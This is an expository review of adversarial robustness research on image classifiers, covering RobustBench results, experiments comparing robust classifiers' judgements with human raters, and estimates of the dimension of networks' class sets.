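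The table shows the leaders on *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, with accuracies in percent. The last column gives the robust accuracy of smaller networks from a public software library released in 2019.

| Test | Year of the leading entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 49.25 |
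| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 2023 | 95.54 | 84.97 | 69.24 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 2023 | 78.62 | 59.68 | 29.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is about 20 percentage points under L-infinity and about 11 under L2. On ImageNet, it is about 19 points. About 7 of the 20 points on CIFAR-10 correspond to attacked images that human raters could not label correctly either.

Progress on the main test seems to have slowed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity in July 2026, none published after 2024. Bunzel ranks a different network first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard lists that network at 73.10%, probably because the leaderboard also accepts results from stronger attacks by outside researchers.

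Robust networks also make more mistakes on unchanged images. According to Bunzel, the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, while the ten most robust networks under L-infinity average 93.65% and 77.94%. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. Robust networks score an average of 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

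A network that scores well under L-infinity may still do badly on images changed beyond the limit. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three L-infinity-trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which usually helps when scores are averaged over many kinds of corruption. On that average, one L-infinity-trained network with extra training data scored 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for the ordinary network.

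### Features that robust networks share with people

The gradients of robust networks can produce recognisable pictures, a sign that these networks see images somewhat as people do. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed a network's gradient until the network assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90% probability. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result still looked like noise, but a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. Only the gradient guided the search, so it must contain information about what these animals look like. Recognisable images were rare, though, and a network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced none.

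Researchers have also used robust networks to design images that influence people and animals. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews these experiments. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) optimized images to control a robust network and found that the effects carried over to human behaviour. Guo and colleagues (2022) and Gaziv and colleagues (2025) found that such images affected responses in the visual cortex of non-human primates. Prince and colleagues (2026) report that robust networks give stronger control over these responses than ordinary networks do.

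These experiments show that people and robust networks use some of the same features, but not that they draw the same boundaries between classes. If a network recognises dogs by their snouts and by the grass around them, changing both will influence people through the snouts, even though people ignore the grass when they name the animal.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) more directly compared people's category judgements with those of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to Reznik and colleagues, Golan's team created images that two networks classified differently, then asked people to classify them. When only one network was robust, people tended to agree with it. When both were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image, which made their answers hard to interpret.

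### Images that divide robust classifiers

Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Its pictures may look odd, but they contain object-like shapes that people can usually classify.

They used four ImageNet classifiers, all trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. Their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 photographs. For each pair of classifiers, the search looked for an image $x$ that the first would assign to class $A$ and the second to class $B$, by minimizing

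$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give. If both probabilities are 0.9, the total is 0.21. If they are 0.99 and 0.1, it is 2.31, so the search cannot succeed by convincing only one classifier.

In each round, the search tried 22 candidate inputs to the generator and moved towards the better ones, without using gradients, for up to 500 rounds. The eight classes were four animals (indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever and lion) and four vehicles (container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane). There were three images for each combination of six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, making 1,008 images in total.

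Sixty people judged 168 images each, with ten people judging each image. They chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows the percentage of individual choices predicted by each classifier and by the majority of the other nine people who judged the same image.

| Comparison | Classifiers | Majority of other people |
|---|---|---|
| Four classifiers, on images aimed at them | 48.6–51.3 | 85.0–86.8 |
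| The same, when the participant was certain | 48.0–52.6 | 92.6–93.5 |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7–73.2 | 85.9 |

Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the four classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, so ambiguous images don't explain the low scores. On a measure that also took confidence into account, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L matched people weakly, and the other two showed no significant match.

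### What selecting for disagreement can show

The average agreement over all four classifiers must be about 50%, whatever people answer. Participants had to choose one of two labels, and the two classifiers in a pair always favoured opposite ones, so every answer agreed with exactly one classifier. The two agreement rates for a pair therefore add up to 100%, and each classifier took part in the same number of pairs.

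The experiment's design does not determine how agreement with people is divided among the classifiers. A classifier that drew its boundaries where people do would have matched them on nearly all of its images, and the others would have done worse. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by using each classifier to generate artificial human answers. The classifier that supplied the answers reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement. With real participants, no classifier matched more than 57.9% of the answers when compared with any other. The experiment shows that none of the four is close to human judgement on these images and that none is clearly closer than the rest.

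The search cannot show how often such disagreements occur in ordinary photographs, because it looked for the rare images that divide two classifiers. It also targeted the classifiers' weaknesses, not the participants'. People may have similar individual weaknesses, but finding them would require a similar search on each person.

Scores on images aimed at other classifiers are a fairer comparison. On these images, the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The 17 additional classifiers, which played no part in creating or selecting the images, averaged 67.3%, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Some bias may remain, because two robust classifiers had already disagreed about every image, and other robust classifiers may share their weaknesses. But the 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as with people,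 so they do not seem to share a single alternative way of classifying these images.

Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more with people. A relationship might still appear over a wider range of robustness, since all 17 were robust, with AutoAttack scores between 38.8% and 61.4%. The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't measure how much adversarial training helped or harmed agreement with people.

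### Measuring the size of a class

Salvatore and colleagues look at the problem from the other side. Instead of asking how people classify a network's difficult images, they ask how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to one class. For class $c$, this set is

$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^{3072} : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\},$$

which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They collect samples from it with the gradient search from random noise described above, and estimate its dimension in two ways.

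The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ be the variances along the samples' principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another. Then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}.$$

Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give only 1.22, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

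The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates the dimension $d$ of a set of samples from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each sample and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The chance that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$, so the second neighbour is at least 10% farther away than the nearest in 83% of cases when $d = 2$, but in only 15% when $d = 20$. The method finds the $d$ that best fits the observed ratios. With too few samples it underestimates high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

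| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| One class of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| One class of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The paper's main illustration compares 3,060 dimensions with about 20. These numbers come from different measures, but the gap is large under either one. Across 18 networks, the dimension falls as robust accuracy rises, and robust ImageNet networks follow the same trend. An ordinary ImageNet network has a participation ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, while photographs of one class have about 20 dimensions.

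CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, gives a similar result. Images it matches closely with "a photo of a bedroom" have a participation ratio above 135,000, about the same as images it matches with a string of random letters.

### The ellipsoid model

To explain why a high dimension would make a network fragile, Salvatore and colleagues replace the set with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, at a random place in the $D$-dimensional space of images. The expected squared L2 distance from a random image to this ellipsoid is about

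$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The ellipsoid is flat in $D-d$ directions, and each of these adds 1/6 to the average squared distance because nothing can reduce the difference there. In the other $d$ directions, only the part of the difference that extends beyond the ellipsoid counts. As $d$ grows, there are fewer flat directions and the ellipsoid comes closer to every image. In the paper's simulation for CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

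Real networks show the same trend. The squared distance from random noise to where the search stopped fell from about 600 for sets with the lowest dimension to nearly zero for those with the highest. Starting the search from photographs gave slightly shorter distances that correlated strongly with those from noise.

However, the model explains little about how easily attacks succeed. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 change that an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows. The formula also gives a squared distance of about 470 for 250 dimensions and 509 for 20. By this measure, the most robust networks have gained nearly all the distance they could, but attacks still succeed on more than a quarter of test images.

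### Why the correlation does not prove the cause

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become fully robust until their sets have about as few dimensions as human concepts. Testing this directly would require training networks to lower the dimension of these sets, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the networks became more robust. None of the 18 networks was trained this way, and the correlation has other possible explanations.

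Robustness may cause the lower dimension. With an ordinary network, a tiny change reaches the target class, so the search stops near its starting point and the samples remain nearly pure noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. With a robust network, the search has to change the image much more, and different starting points can acquire the same shapes. This would lower the dimension of the samples even if lower dimension did not help make the network robust. It would also help explain why dimension and distance are related, since the same search produces both.

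The 90% threshold may contribute too. Ordinary networks often give the correct class a probability of at least 95%, but robust ones typically give it 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly. An ordinary network's set therefore includes typical photographs, while a robust network's set includes only images it classifies with unusually high confidence, which may vary less.

The comparison with people is also indirect, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs in a dataset rather than all the images people would recognise. A cat photograph with faint noise still shows a cat, and the noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions. The set of images that people call cats therefore extends at least slightly in every direction.

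A low dimension would not be enough by itself, because a network's set could have the right number of dimensions but vary in the wrong directions. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the networks' samples with those in natural photographs. Even for the most robust networks, the overlap was only slightly greater than for random directions.

### Would a better distance close the gap?

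A better distance would correct errors close to the training images. For example, it could make the network robust to a slight shift of a sharp edge, which the usual L-infinity limit excludes. But adversarial training only constrains how the network treats images within the radius around each training image. As Reznik and colleagues point out, it does not directly constrain where the decision boundaries should be farther away.

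Even with a perfect perceptual distance, robust classifiers could still see some images differently from people. Suppose training ensured that a classifier gave the same label to any two images that people cannot tell apart. This rule would not determine the label of a generated picture halfway between a lion and a race car, or of noise that the network classifies as a cat, because people can easily tell both apart from every training photograph. Part of the gap between classifiers and people therefore concerns what the network learns about images far from its training data.

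A larger radius could include more of these images, but it would also include visible changes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that separates the changes that preserve the label from those that don't is as hard as constructing a classifier.

More varied training data can raise robust accuracy without any change in the distance. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 trained only on the original training images reached 57.14% robust accuracy in 2020, and one also trained on synthetic images reached 70.69% in 2023 under the same L-infinity limit. It is less clear whether such data also bring a network closer to human judgement, since robust accuracy did not predict agreement with people among the 17 ImageNet classifiers.

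The choice of distance may still affect how well classifiers agree with people. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained to be robust to L-infinity changes of 4/255 and leave open whether other definitions of robustness would give different results. A direct test would compare networks that differ only in the distance used during training.

They suggest instead training classifiers to model what images of each class look like. Such a classifier has to learn something about the whole range of images in a class, including regions where adversarial training gives it no guidance. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these models predicted human judgements better than the purely discriminative networks tested, which learn only to tell classes apart. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) found that classifiers built from text-to-image generators make errors similar to people's. Nobody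 has yet shown that these classifiers also draw more human-like boundaries between classes on ImageNet.
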